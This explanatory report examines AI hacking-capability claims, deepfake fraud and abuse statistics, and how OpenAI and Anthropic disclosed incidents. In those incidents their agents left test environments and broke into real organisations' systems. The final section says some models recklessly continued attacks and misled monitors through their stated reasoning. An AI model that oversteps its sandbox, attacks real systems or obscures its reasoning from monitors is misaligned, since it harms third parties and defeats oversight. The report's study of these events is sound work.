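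Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some tests of Mythos Preview used an early version, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. In May, AISI published results for a newer version, which Shah quotes in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). On AISI's test ranges, this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and did not complete Cooling Tower, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

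Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. A model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed three or fewer times out of ten about 27% of the time, and six or more times about 26% of the time, so the rise from three to six could be luck. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence that it was stronger.

### What the small open models were shown

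The most widely cited challenge came from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reported that small, cheap open models had "recovered much of the same analysis" when tested on the flaws described in Anthropic's announcement. If so, attackers already had access to much of the capability Anthropic was withholding.

But Fort's models did not have to search for the flaws. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* explains that they received the relevant part of the code, a description of the kind of flaw to look for and hints about it. Mythos Preview started with an entire program and a short instruction to find a vulnerability, although Anthropic's system ranked the files and assigned each copy of the model a different file.

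Semgrep, which also sells tools for scanning code, reran one case in *Needles and haystacks*, giving the models different amounts of help. No model found the flaw when given the whole file. The models came closer when Semgrep narrowed the task to the function containing the flaw, but none identified it reliably until they were given a precise description of how it worked.

The amount of help matters because most code is harmless. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of them dangerous, and a model recognises the dangerous one 90% of the time but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. The model looks excellent when it is shown only the dangerous function, but if it scans the whole program, it produces about 500 false alarms that a person has to check to find the one real flaw.

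Fort accepted that his first test had given models the right piece of code, and ran a harder one. For *System Over Model*, he built a simple scanner that ran cheap models over the entire core of two operating systems. He reported that it found real flaws, including one of the main examples from Anthropic's announcement. This is much better evidence than the first test that a good search system can make up for a weaker model. The scanner's practical value depends on how many false alarms someone has to examine for each real flaw. Fort also ran the test after Anthropic had published the example, so he knew where that flaw was even if the models did not.

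AISLE's commercial interest is opposite to Anthropic's. The company profits if customers believe that the system around a model matters more than the model, and it has advertised its product as "Mythos at home". Its track record is still relevant. Fort says the public record credits AISLE with five flaws and Anthropic with one in an April release of OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the web's traffic. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reasonably noted that the replications challenged the model's exclusivity but did not dispute its overall performance.

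Independent commentators had to judge the claim mostly from documents. On the day of the announcement, the developer Willison (2026) accepted the case for restricting the model in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a sceptic who did not doubt some of the results but complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model or tell what role people had played. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin said "I'm 50/50 on that" in response to a charge that his own coverage was alarmist.

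### Epoch AI's review

In June 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence, treating the ability to exploit flaws separately from the ability to find them.

For exploitation, it combined about fifteen tests into one index and plotted models' scores by release date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, but several newer tests showed a clear gap between the models. On older tests, both scored close to the maximum, which made them look more alike than they were.

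Two of those newer tests came largely from universities. One, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws that developers have already fixed in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, and a program scores each attempt. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview achieved the highest level of control on 21 of the 41. Only one other model reached that level, on two flaws, with the help of a proprietary system. The other test, ExploitGym, uses 898 fixed flaws. With a two-hour limit and the usual security defences turned off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 did so in 15.

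Anthropic ran its own models on both tests. It then gave the full ExploitBench transcripts to the researchers who built that test, and they verified the results. Epoch AI attributes much of Mythos Preview's lead in the index to four tests: these two, AISI's cyber ranges, and a test of financial software that Anthropic helped create. Only AISI's test was run entirely by an outsider, and it also showed a clear advance, so the overall finding does not depend on Anthropic's claims.

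The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws recorded across 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Partners also praised the model. Mozilla compared it to an elite security researcher, and Palo Alto Networks said models of this class had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI cautioned that the partners had received free credits and were not neutral.

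Project Glasswing also changed how much effort went into the search. A rise of 262% means 3.6 times as many flaws as before. If organisations had searched 3.6 times as much code with an older model of equal accuracy, they might have found just as many. To separate the effect of the newer model from that of the extra searching, someone would have to give both models the same software and budget.

The closest thing to such a comparison was a test on curl, a widely used program for transferring data whose maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five problems, of which only one was a real flaw, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Those tools may have left little to find, but Fort reports in a later version of his article that curl has since confirmed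 12 more vulnerabilities. Unless all 12 are in code added since the test, Mythos Preview missed some.

Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That could save maintainers a great deal of time, but it is a smaller advance than most readers inferred from the announcement.

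### GPT-6 on AISI's hardest network

After April, AISI built harder ranges because tests on a network without defences could no longer distinguish the best models. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest of these ranges in every completed run.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design, and nobody deliberately planted a way in. The models received a goal and a connection to the network, without passwords or further instructions. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) give the details:

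| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated equipment fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. These results are much less likely to be due to luck than those from April. A model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed twelve times in a row only about 3% of the time.

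The test conditions made the task easier. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do. The network's computers had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. One standard Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration error also let the models reach protected systems more directly than AISI had intended. Unlike most companies' networks, the test network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

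AISI pointed out that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could also improve the models' results. It did not measure uplift.

News coverage was less restrained about speed. Constantin (2026) is headlined *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. Five hours is less than a third of the median time, so the headline probably describes one of the fastest runs.

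The testing firm Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". The same model beat Zero Energy, which AISI calls hardened, every time. Both findings can be correct if Irregular's targets had stronger defences. The definition of "hardened" matters because OpenAI counts a model as a "Critical" risk if, among other things, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

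### Which parts of the April claim held up

Anthropic was right that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploiting software flaws. Outside researchers also found this with tests that Anthropic had not designed, though the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The thousands of flaws also look real, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. That total comes from interested parties, but the rise in publicly recorded flaws supports it. Nobody has shown that finding the partners' 10,000 required Mythos Preview.

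Anthropic also predicted that other developers' models would soon have similar abilities. GPT-5.5 came close within weeks, and by December OpenAI's models could take over a much better defended network than the one AISI had used in April. In May, Anthropic estimated that models at this level would become widely available in 6 to 12 months. That estimate is harder to judge because developers now release strong models with safeguards that block some uses.

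No test can settle whether Anthropic needed to restrict the model, because nobody can observe how many attacks would have followed if everyone had been given access in April. Epoch AI thought that companies would have had to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks, which seems plausible.

### Rerunning a test and reconstructing an attack

A capability claim describes what a model does under stated conditions, which others can recreate. If their results differ from the company's, they can change one condition at a time to find out why, as Semgrep did with AISLE's test.

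A real attack happens once, so investigators cannot rerun the GTG-1002 espionage campaign to see whether Claude again does 80 to 90% of the work. They can only examine the evidence the campaign left behind, most importantly the conversations that Anthropic holds. A laboratory test could show that Claude was able to do the same tasks, but not that it did them in the real attack.

Rerunning tests also has limits. Testers need access to the model, which most lacked in April. They also need the right version, as the confusion over the two versions of Mythos Preview showed. Old tests become less informative once their answers are public, because a model may have memorised the answers in training. This is partly why Carlini and colleagues searched for unknown flaws, which a model cannot have memorised.

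Even a perfect capability test would not show how often criminals use the ability. AISI's December results show that two models with their safeguards off can take over a protected network for a few hundred dollars, but not whether anyone outside a laboratory has done it. A few weeks without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that a model is harmless, because safeguards may be working, criminals may be slow to act, or attacks may have gone unnoticed. Some sceptics nevertheless argued that Mythos could not be very dangerous because the release of the comparable GPT-5.5 had caused no catastrophe.

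## Deepfakes: counted fraud and neglected sexual abuse

A deepfake is an AI-made image, video or recording that imitates a real person. Criminals use deepfakes to pass a bank's identity checks or to pose as a company's finance chief, and banks pay for software that detects the fakes. Other people use the same technology to make sexual images of classmates, colleagues and celebrities, who rarely buy from security vendors. If commercial demand shapes the public evidence, there should be many figures on the fraud and few on the sexual abuse. There are many figures on the fraud, but the most quoted ones do not measure what people use them to show.

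### Signicat's 2,137%

In February 2025 Signicat, a European firm that checks identities for banks, announced that fraud attempts using deepfakes had grown by 2,137% in three years. According to Fintech News Switzerland, the figure came from Signicat's own fraud detection, where deepfakes rose from 0.1% of fraud attempts in 2021 to 6.5% in 2024. Treasury Today's *Fraud attempts with deepfakes have increased by 2137%* (2025) reprints the press release, which goes straight from the growth figure to a survey of more than 1,200 people in the finance industry. Readers could easily think the figure came from the survey.

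Signicat's chief product and marketing officer told Insurance Times that these were shares of "all fraud attempts we detected". They therefore leave out deepfakes that fooled Signicat, and they don't measure losses. As with Anthropic's banned accounts, better detection alone could raise them. Because they are shares of fraud attempts rather than of all identity checks, a bank can't tell from them what proportion of applicants use deepfakes.

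The published numbers do not fit together either. A rise from 0.1% to 6.5% is 65-fold, while a 2,137% increase is about 22-fold, and rounding does not explain the gap. Both could be right if the 2,137% refers to the number of deepfake attempts and total fraud attempts fell by about two-thirds, but the survey found that fraud was increasing.

Two months later Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, repeated the claim in a speech, *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity* (Barr, 2025). He said that deepfake attacks had "seen a twentyfold increase over the last three years". He cited Signicat's press release in a footnote, but in the sentence itself he did not mention Signicat or say that these were attempts one firm had detected. Barr spoke in a personal capacity, so the Federal Reserve did not formally adopt the figure, but the speech was still useful to other vendors.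 In *Fed’s Michael Barr Urges Financial Institutions to Combat Deepfakes With Advanced AI*, Borkar wrote on behalf of the vendor Illuma that Barr had issued an urgent call for banks to invest in defences against deepfakes.

### Deloitte's $40 billion

Deloitte's *Deepfake banking fraud risk on the rise* forecasts that generative AI could push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. Deloitte is a consultancy that advises companies on fraud. Its staff scored each of the 26 fraud types the FBI tracks for how much generative AI might worsen it, then assumed growth rates under three scenarios. They did not count any crimes involving AI. In the most conservative scenario, losses reach about $22 billion, according to Biometric Update's *Deloitte predicts losses of up to $40B from generative AI-powered fraud*.

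The starting figure of $12.3 billion is close to the $12.5 billion that victims reported to the FBI in 2023 for all internet crime. DuckDuckGoose, a firm that sells deepfake detection, nevertheless presents the $12.3 billion as "deepfake-enabled financial crime" on its page *Deepfake Scams Are Reshaping Financial Crime*. Deloitte has also reused the forecast in a document from its advisory business.

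The forecast looks accurate so far, but losses could reach $40 billion in 2027 without AI having caused the increase. Deloitte's growth rate of 32% a year implies losses of about $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI's total for that year was $20.9 billion. Losses grew even faster between 2020 and 2023, from $4.2 billion to $12.5 billion, although generative AI was then new or not yet available to most scammers.

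### Eight million deepfakes

In February 2026 the UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* stated, without giving a source, that people had shared an estimated eight million deepfakes in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. A year earlier, according to Biometric Update's *UK government declares deepfakes ‘greatest challenge of the online age’*, the government had published the same figure as a projection for 2025. The later estimate matches a forecast made before most of the year had happened. Another UK government case study says that around eight million deepfakes were shared, without the word "estimated".

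The number may have come from DeepMedia, a company that makes detection tools. Bright Defense's *Deepfake Statistics* credits both figures to DeepMedia, via Reuters. Reuters published the 500,000 figure in May 2023 as DeepMedia's forecast for that year. The origin of the eight million is less certain. It is exactly sixteen times 500,000, which is what a forecaster would get by assuming that the number doubles every six months for two years.

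People who repeat the figure credit the source where they found it. In Down To Earth's *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, a computer scientist attributes it to the security firm DeepStrike. DeepStrike's *Deepfake Statistics 2025* now says that the figure came from the British government and that no authoritative system counts every deepfake on the internet. In *1,500% Surge in Deepfakes*, Colman credits a "UK government study". Colman runs Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, and adds that the number seems small compared with what the company has observed.

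### The FBI's first count of AI-related complaints

The FBI, which does not sell detection software, collects complaints from the public through its Internet Crime Complaint Center. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to label those related to AI. The report counts 22,364 such complaints, 2.2% of the total, with losses of $893 million, 4.3% of all reported losses.

The label applies to any complaint that "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so it depends on what victims wrote. Many victims cannot tell that a scammer used AI, so they do not mention it. The FBI makes this point about investment scams, where complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of more than $8.6 billion in losses. The security publication SecureWorld therefore calls the total for labelled complaints "a floor, not a ceiling" in *FBI* (2026), and recommends that companies consider deepfake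 detection tools.

But the label can also include complaints that didn't involve AI. Someone who lost money to a fake company that promised profits from an "AI trading robot" would mention AI even if a person had written every message. A victim may also guess wrongly that a caller's voice was cloned. The FBI assigns each complaint at most one crime type, and the AI complaints in its breakdown by type add up to only 13,496. The other 40% of AI complaints have no listed type, compared with 24% of all complaints. Some of these AI complaints may mention AI without describing an identifiable crime. Nobody has measured how many complaints the label misses or wrongly includes, so the true number could be higher or lower than 22,364.

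The breakdown also shows what disappears when money is the measure of harm:

| Type of complaint | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email fraud | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support scams | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and family scams | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
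| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | $1.4 million | 5.2% |
| Crimes against children (overlaps with other types) | 214 | $9,866 | 0.1% |

Deloitte predicted AI-related losses of up to $11.5 billion from business email fraud by 2027. The FBI's figure of $30.3 million is far smaller, and even that could depend on very few cases, as in the loss surveys described earlier. In 2024 thieves took $25 million from the engineering firm Arup by using deepfakes to impersonate an employee's colleagues on a single video call. One such theft in the United States would almost double the FBI's figure.

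A ranking by financial loss does not show how serious crimes against children are. The 214 complaints involve sexual abuse and exploitation, but their combined loss was $9,866, less than victims often lose in a single investment scam.

### What detection researchers studied

In *The Deepfakes We Missed* (May 2026), Raza argues that academic researchers spent nearly a decade preparing for fake videos of politicians while people used deepfakes mainly for sexual abuse and fraud. Raza found no documented case of a deepfake video deciding any of the many national elections held in 2024.

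To measure research effort, Raza searched a database of academic papers with 40 queries and filtered the results by topic, citations and place of publication. This left 438 papers from 2017 to 2025. A program then assigned each one to a category based on keywords in its title and abstract. Raza set aside 49 papers, such as general surveys, that addressed no particular threat. The remaining 389 fell into these groups:

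| Subject of the detection research | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fake video of public figures | 276 | 71.0% |
| Fake audio | 111 | 28.5% |
| Sexual images of private people | 1 | 0.3% |
| Fakes spread through messaging apps | 1 | 0.3% |
| Fakes during live calls | 0 | 0% |

Nobody checked a sample of the labels by hand, but moderate errors would not change the result. About 34 of the 438 labels were low-confidence. If all 34 papers belonged in the category for sexual images of private people, that category would still make up only 9% of the total. Raza had the program settle ties in favour of the rarest category, which biases the count against the paper's argument.

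The choice of papers is a bigger weakness. Work on sexual images often appears at conferences on security or on how people use technology, and Raza acknowledges that the sample includes few papers from them. According to the main text, such conferences pass the filter, but the appendix's list of accepted venues omits two of the most relevant, CHI and FAccT. The true number of papers on sexual images is therefore probably higher than one, though it would have to be far higher to approach the 276.

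"Public figures" is also a loose description of those 276 papers. Researchers test detectors on standard collections of faces, some of which show paid actors, and the program classifies a paper that uses them as work on public figures. A detector trained on these collections might also recognise a face swapped into a pornographic video. Raza looked for papers that had tested such a detector on sexual images and found none, so it is unknown whether the existing detectors would help.

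### How firm the evidence on harm is

Raza drew the other half of the comparison from FBI reports, a public database of AI incidents, surveys of victims, well-known cases and figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and gets them removed. Raza claims only that these sources show the direction and rough size of the harm, and does not add their figures together.

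The foundation's analysts identified 13 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Extra searching alone is unlikely to explain this 265-fold increase. Raza cites the figures as evidence about images that people make of their own acquaintances, but they do not quite support that use because they cover abuse videos regardless of who made them.

Raza calls those images the largest category of harm by number of victims but gives no total. Raza's main example is a wave of deepfakes in South Korean schools in 2024, which Raza says had thousands of victims. One of the two news reports Raza cites for this gives a much lower figure in its headline, the education ministry's count of 799 students and 31 teachers. Many victims may never have come forward, but the ministry's count does not show that.

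The evidence on fraud is weaker still. Raza writes that the FBI has flagged cases involving synthetic media since 2022 and that reported losses are in the billions. But the FBI report says the AI label was not captured in 2023 or 2024, and the losses it reports under that label for 2025 are below $1 billion. Raza also describes scam calls with cloned voices as the fastest-growing harm by financial loss. The FBI has only one year of AI data, and calls imitating a relative in distress cost victims just over $5 million that year.

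Older evidence supports the claim that sexual deepfakes are common, but makes the division between public figures and private people less clear. Biometric Update's *UK faces down threat of deepfakes that demean, defraud, disinform* reports that a campaign group counted more than 276,000 such videos on the most popular deepfake sites. It also cites a survey by Ofcom, the British media regulator, in which just under two-thirds of adults who had seen a sexual deepfake said it showed a celebrity or public figure, and 15% said it showed someone they knew. Deepfakes of private people circulate among fewer people, so a survey of viewers will miss many of them.

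### Who counted the Grok images

The largest public case began in late December 2025. Users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The women and journalists drew attention to it. Reuters counted 102 requests to put people in bikinis during ten minutes on 2 January, and Grok fully complied with at least 21 of them.

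Two non-profit groups then measured the scale. AI Forensics collected about 20,000 images that Grok had made over the holidays and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images and estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate for children rests on about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. The Center did not check the original photographs, so it could not say how many people had consented or were already wearing very little.

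The Internet Watch Foundation found sexual images of girls aged about 11 to 13 on a dark web forum, where users said they had made them with Grok.

Foundations and private donors pay for most of the two non-profits' work, and news customers pay for Reuters'. The Internet Watch Foundation gets much of its income from internet companies' membership fees, so industry money supports some of this evidence. These groups have interests too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate campaigns for regulation of social media, and X had sued it over earlier research. One of the first published estimates, roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute, came from a vendor, Copyleaks, which sells tools for detecting AI-made content.

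### A million reports that were mostly not about AI-made images

Charities and governments can also produce a misleading count. American technology companies report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house that gets much of its money from the US government. The reports it received that were linked to generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 485,000 in the first half of 2025, and news stories presented this as a flood of AI-made abuse images. The 2025 total passed one million.

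In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that the vast majority of the AI-related reports to NCMEC had come from Amazon, which had been scanning data it collected to train AI models. Amazon compared the files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, a method that mostly finds old photographs and videos of real children. NCMEC's category covers any report with a connection to generative AI, so it included abuse images found in training data as well as images made by a model. Amazon had also set its scanner to flag doubtful matches, which produced false alarms. NCMEC said it could do little with the reports because Amazon did not say where the files came from.

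If Amazon sent 900,000 reports, the other companies together sent about 100,000, which would be 50% more than the 2024 total rather than a fifteenfold increase. One company changed what it scanned, and readers took the name of a category literally.

The discovery was still important, because a model trained on abuse images may learn to produce them. It was simply evidence about training data.

### Is the neglect due to a lack of buyers?

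A lack of buyers explains the gaps in vendors' statistics better than it explains the gaps in academic research. Signicat can count deepfakes because banks pay it to check faces, and it can use the count to advertise those checks. No comparable customer pays a firm to monitor school group chats. But if buyers also determined what academics study, there should be many papers on detecting cloned voices during live phone calls, since banks and telecoms companies have good reason to want this, and Raza found none. Most of the papers Raza did find concerned public figures, a problem with few obvious corporate customers.

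Raza gives three other reasons for the academic pattern. Researchers can publish more easily if they test a detector on a familiar collection of faces, because reviewers can compare the score with earlier ones. A fake video of a president attracts more press coverage and funding than a thousand private cases. And researchers can't legally collect sexual images of children or ethically share sexual images of adults without their consent.

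Legal limits convincingly explain the shortage of detectors, since a detector needs examples to learn from. They do not explain the shortage of basic facts, such as how many people have been victims, because researchers can survey people without possessing images. They also do not explain the neglect of live phone calls, although phone companies and the police rarely share recordings of scams.

Victims' reluctance to report affects the statistics more than the research. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images. It warns that shame and fear often stop victims from asking for help, so any count based on complaints will be too low. Fraud victims also feel shame, but a bank may record the theft even if the customer doesn't report it. In the Grok case, by contrast, the images were public, so outsiders could count them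 within days without waiting for a victim to complain or a customer to pay.

Detection may also be less useful to these victims than to a bank, which needs to know whether a face is real. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself already knows it is fake and needs the website hosting it to take it down. Services such as StopNCII.org help platforms recognise copies of an image from its digital fingerprint, which works equally well for real and fake images. Raza accepts that such victims mainly need a way to get help, and wants researchers to build detectors that fit into these services. Some of the gap in detection research may therefore reflect a sensible judgement about what would help.

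Governments can also create demand for protection against sexual deepfakes. The UK government is paying for tests of software that detects deepfakes used for sexual abuse as well as fraud, and in early 2026 it planned to use its online safety law to make platforms act against sexual deepfakes before anyone complains. Platforms would then have a reason to buy protection, while the legal limits on research data and the shame that victims feel would stay much the same. If vendors then begin to publish regular figures on sexual deepfakes, the lack of buyers was probably a large part of why they had not done so before.

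## What AI developers disclose about their own failures

AI developers usually have evidence when their own systems fail, whereas sexual deepfakes go uncounted partly because few customers would pay for a count. But a developer that publishes this evidence may lose customers or attract lawsuits and regulators. According to Forrester, security vendors reveal their own breaches only when forced to. Yet in July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

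A company can also leave its failures undisclosed because it never learns of them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established policy for outsiders to report security flaws. Only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI, and the reports these vendors most often refused were about false output or ways around a model's safeguards.

### Who found the break-ins, and when

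Both companies had been measuring how well their models could hack, with the usual safeguards off, in environments that were supposed to have no open internet connection.

Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, was the first to notice OpenAI's agents. It stopped the intrusion and published an account on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's internal network prompted an investigation. On 20 July OpenAI connected its models to the break-in and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) told the public.

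Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review two days after OpenAI's announcement and found three incidents within a day. The two victims it reached had not noticed the incidents. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* pointed out that Anthropic went public before it had reached the third victim. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

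| | OpenAI | Anthropic's first three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | 11–13 July | April onwards |
| First to notice | Hugging Face | Anthropic |
| Developer identifies its models' role | 20 July | 24 July |
| Developer notifies victims | 20 July | 27 July |
| Developer tells the public | 21 July | 30 July |

Both developers published within a week of learning about the incidents. Most of the delay came before that, as the January incident went unnoticed for at least six months. Each disclosure also followed someone else's, so if Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, the public might not have heard about any of these cases.

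The law probably did not require either company to tell the public. Neither cited such a duty in its first announcement, and incident-reporting laws such as California's mainly concern what developers must tell the government.

### How the first accounts changed

OpenAI first said that its security team had discovered the suspicious activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the August report revealed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team had seen agents reach the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Two weeks later the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant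 the events were.

These facts, the most embarrassing in the case, came out five weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI had called its early findings preliminary and may not have known all of them in July. But it was slower to give details than its victim, Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed, with the seven-bullet update OpenAI published alongside it.

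Anthropic's first account was also more favourable to the company than its second. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It said that a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the test machines online, and that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic took some comfort from the fact that its newest model stopped once it identified its target as real. In a later assessment, Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also found that the newest model may have stopped by chance, because it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

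Both companies' later accounts were more damaging to them than their first, though two cases can't establish a rule. Anthropic blamed its weak early analysis on wanting to disclose quickly. That trade-off is real, because a developer that waits for a complete investigation leaves other possible victims uninformed.

Both companies still withhold some information. Anthropic has not named the victims and has released only one of the transcripts. OpenAI refers to another affected service as "Organization 1". Protecting victims is a good reason to withhold their names, but journalists then cannot ask them whether the developer's account is right.

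### What outsiders can confirm

In *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, Siddik (2026) reviewed the OpenAI and Anthropic cases in July and identified the review's most immediate limitation as its reliance on unaudited accounts from the companies involved. Siddik therefore labels every claim about the incidents preliminary. Siddik also warns that Anthropic's report does not corroborate OpenAI's, because the two describe different events, and that neither shows how often such incidents happen. The companies have published much more since then, but most of the evidence still comes from them.

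Siddik calls OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts complementary rather than independent. That seems too strict for the break-in itself, because Hugging Face had its own records and published before it knew that OpenAI was involved. When the two companies compared their findings, several details matched. Hugging Face does have its own interests, since it depends on people sharing AI models openly, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, used the incident to argue that no company can solve AI safety "working in secret". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Delangue also praised OpenAI's cooperation, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its restricted security programme. But none of this gave Hugging Face a reason to invent a break-in at its own company.

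Hugging Face cannot confirm what happened inside OpenAI, such as who saw the June alert and why they let the test continue. The security vendor CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's findings, but OpenAI had retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, and CrowdStrike was already a partner in OpenAI's Daybreak programme. Two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate report on the same day as OpenAI's. OpenAI describes their investigation as covering the models' behaviour, which would not explain why its staff missed the warnings.

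There is less outside evidence for Anthropic's incidents, since the victims are anonymous and had not noticed them. The number of known incidents depends on how well Anthropic searched. After its first search missed the January case, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. The review found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. However, Claude can miss incidents when it checks Claude's transcripts. When Anthropic tested some of its new monitors on the incident that worried it most, the monitors missed it because the model's stated reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

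Contractors do some of the testing. One of them, Irregular, built the environments in which all four of Anthropic's incidents occurred and has also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic says that such partners provide independent assessments, but a contractor that wants more work has a reason not to embarrass its client. Irregular also had to explain its own part in the failure, since neither it nor Anthropic had known that the machines were online. It helped Anthropic conduct the review while running its own investigation.

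### Candour and advertising

If admissions that hurt the company making them deserve extra trust, Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence of candour than OpenAI's. The victims in Anthropic's case had noticed nothing, so the company could probably have kept quiet. The victim in OpenAI's case had already gone public, and the name of an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation, so somebody might have linked the incident to OpenAI even if the company had said nothing.

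Disclosing a failure can also be advertising. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether Anthropic's disclosure was a real worry or marketing. That question applies more to OpenAI, which called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and, in the same announcement, encouraged defenders to apply for access to its models. Anthropic wrote that Claude had used basic techniques and had found no complex flaws, which would do little to promote a hacking model. But its post still flattered the company by listing ways its incidents compared well with OpenAI's.

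The most credible parts of these accounts are the details with no advertising value, such as a developer's staff seeing an alert and letting the test continue, or a developer overlooking a break-in for half a year. Both companies volunteered such details, though OpenAI did so only after weeks of pressure to say more. These disclosures make it less likely that the companies invented or exaggerated the incidents, but the companies may still have left out other failures.

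### The European Commission's inquiries

The disclosures also drew a regulator's attention. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October 2026 the European Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters.

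It is uncertain how far the Commission can act on the disclosed break-ins. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but all the break-ins happened before that date. Some lawyers also argue that the law's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

A formal investigation could obtain documents that neither company would volunteer. It could also discourage other developers from disclosing their own failures, because the two companies under scrutiny are the ones that published theirs. A developer that never searched its transcripts would have nothing to disclose and might face no questions.

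### Evaluators inside the companies

Both developers have since given outsiders more access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models.

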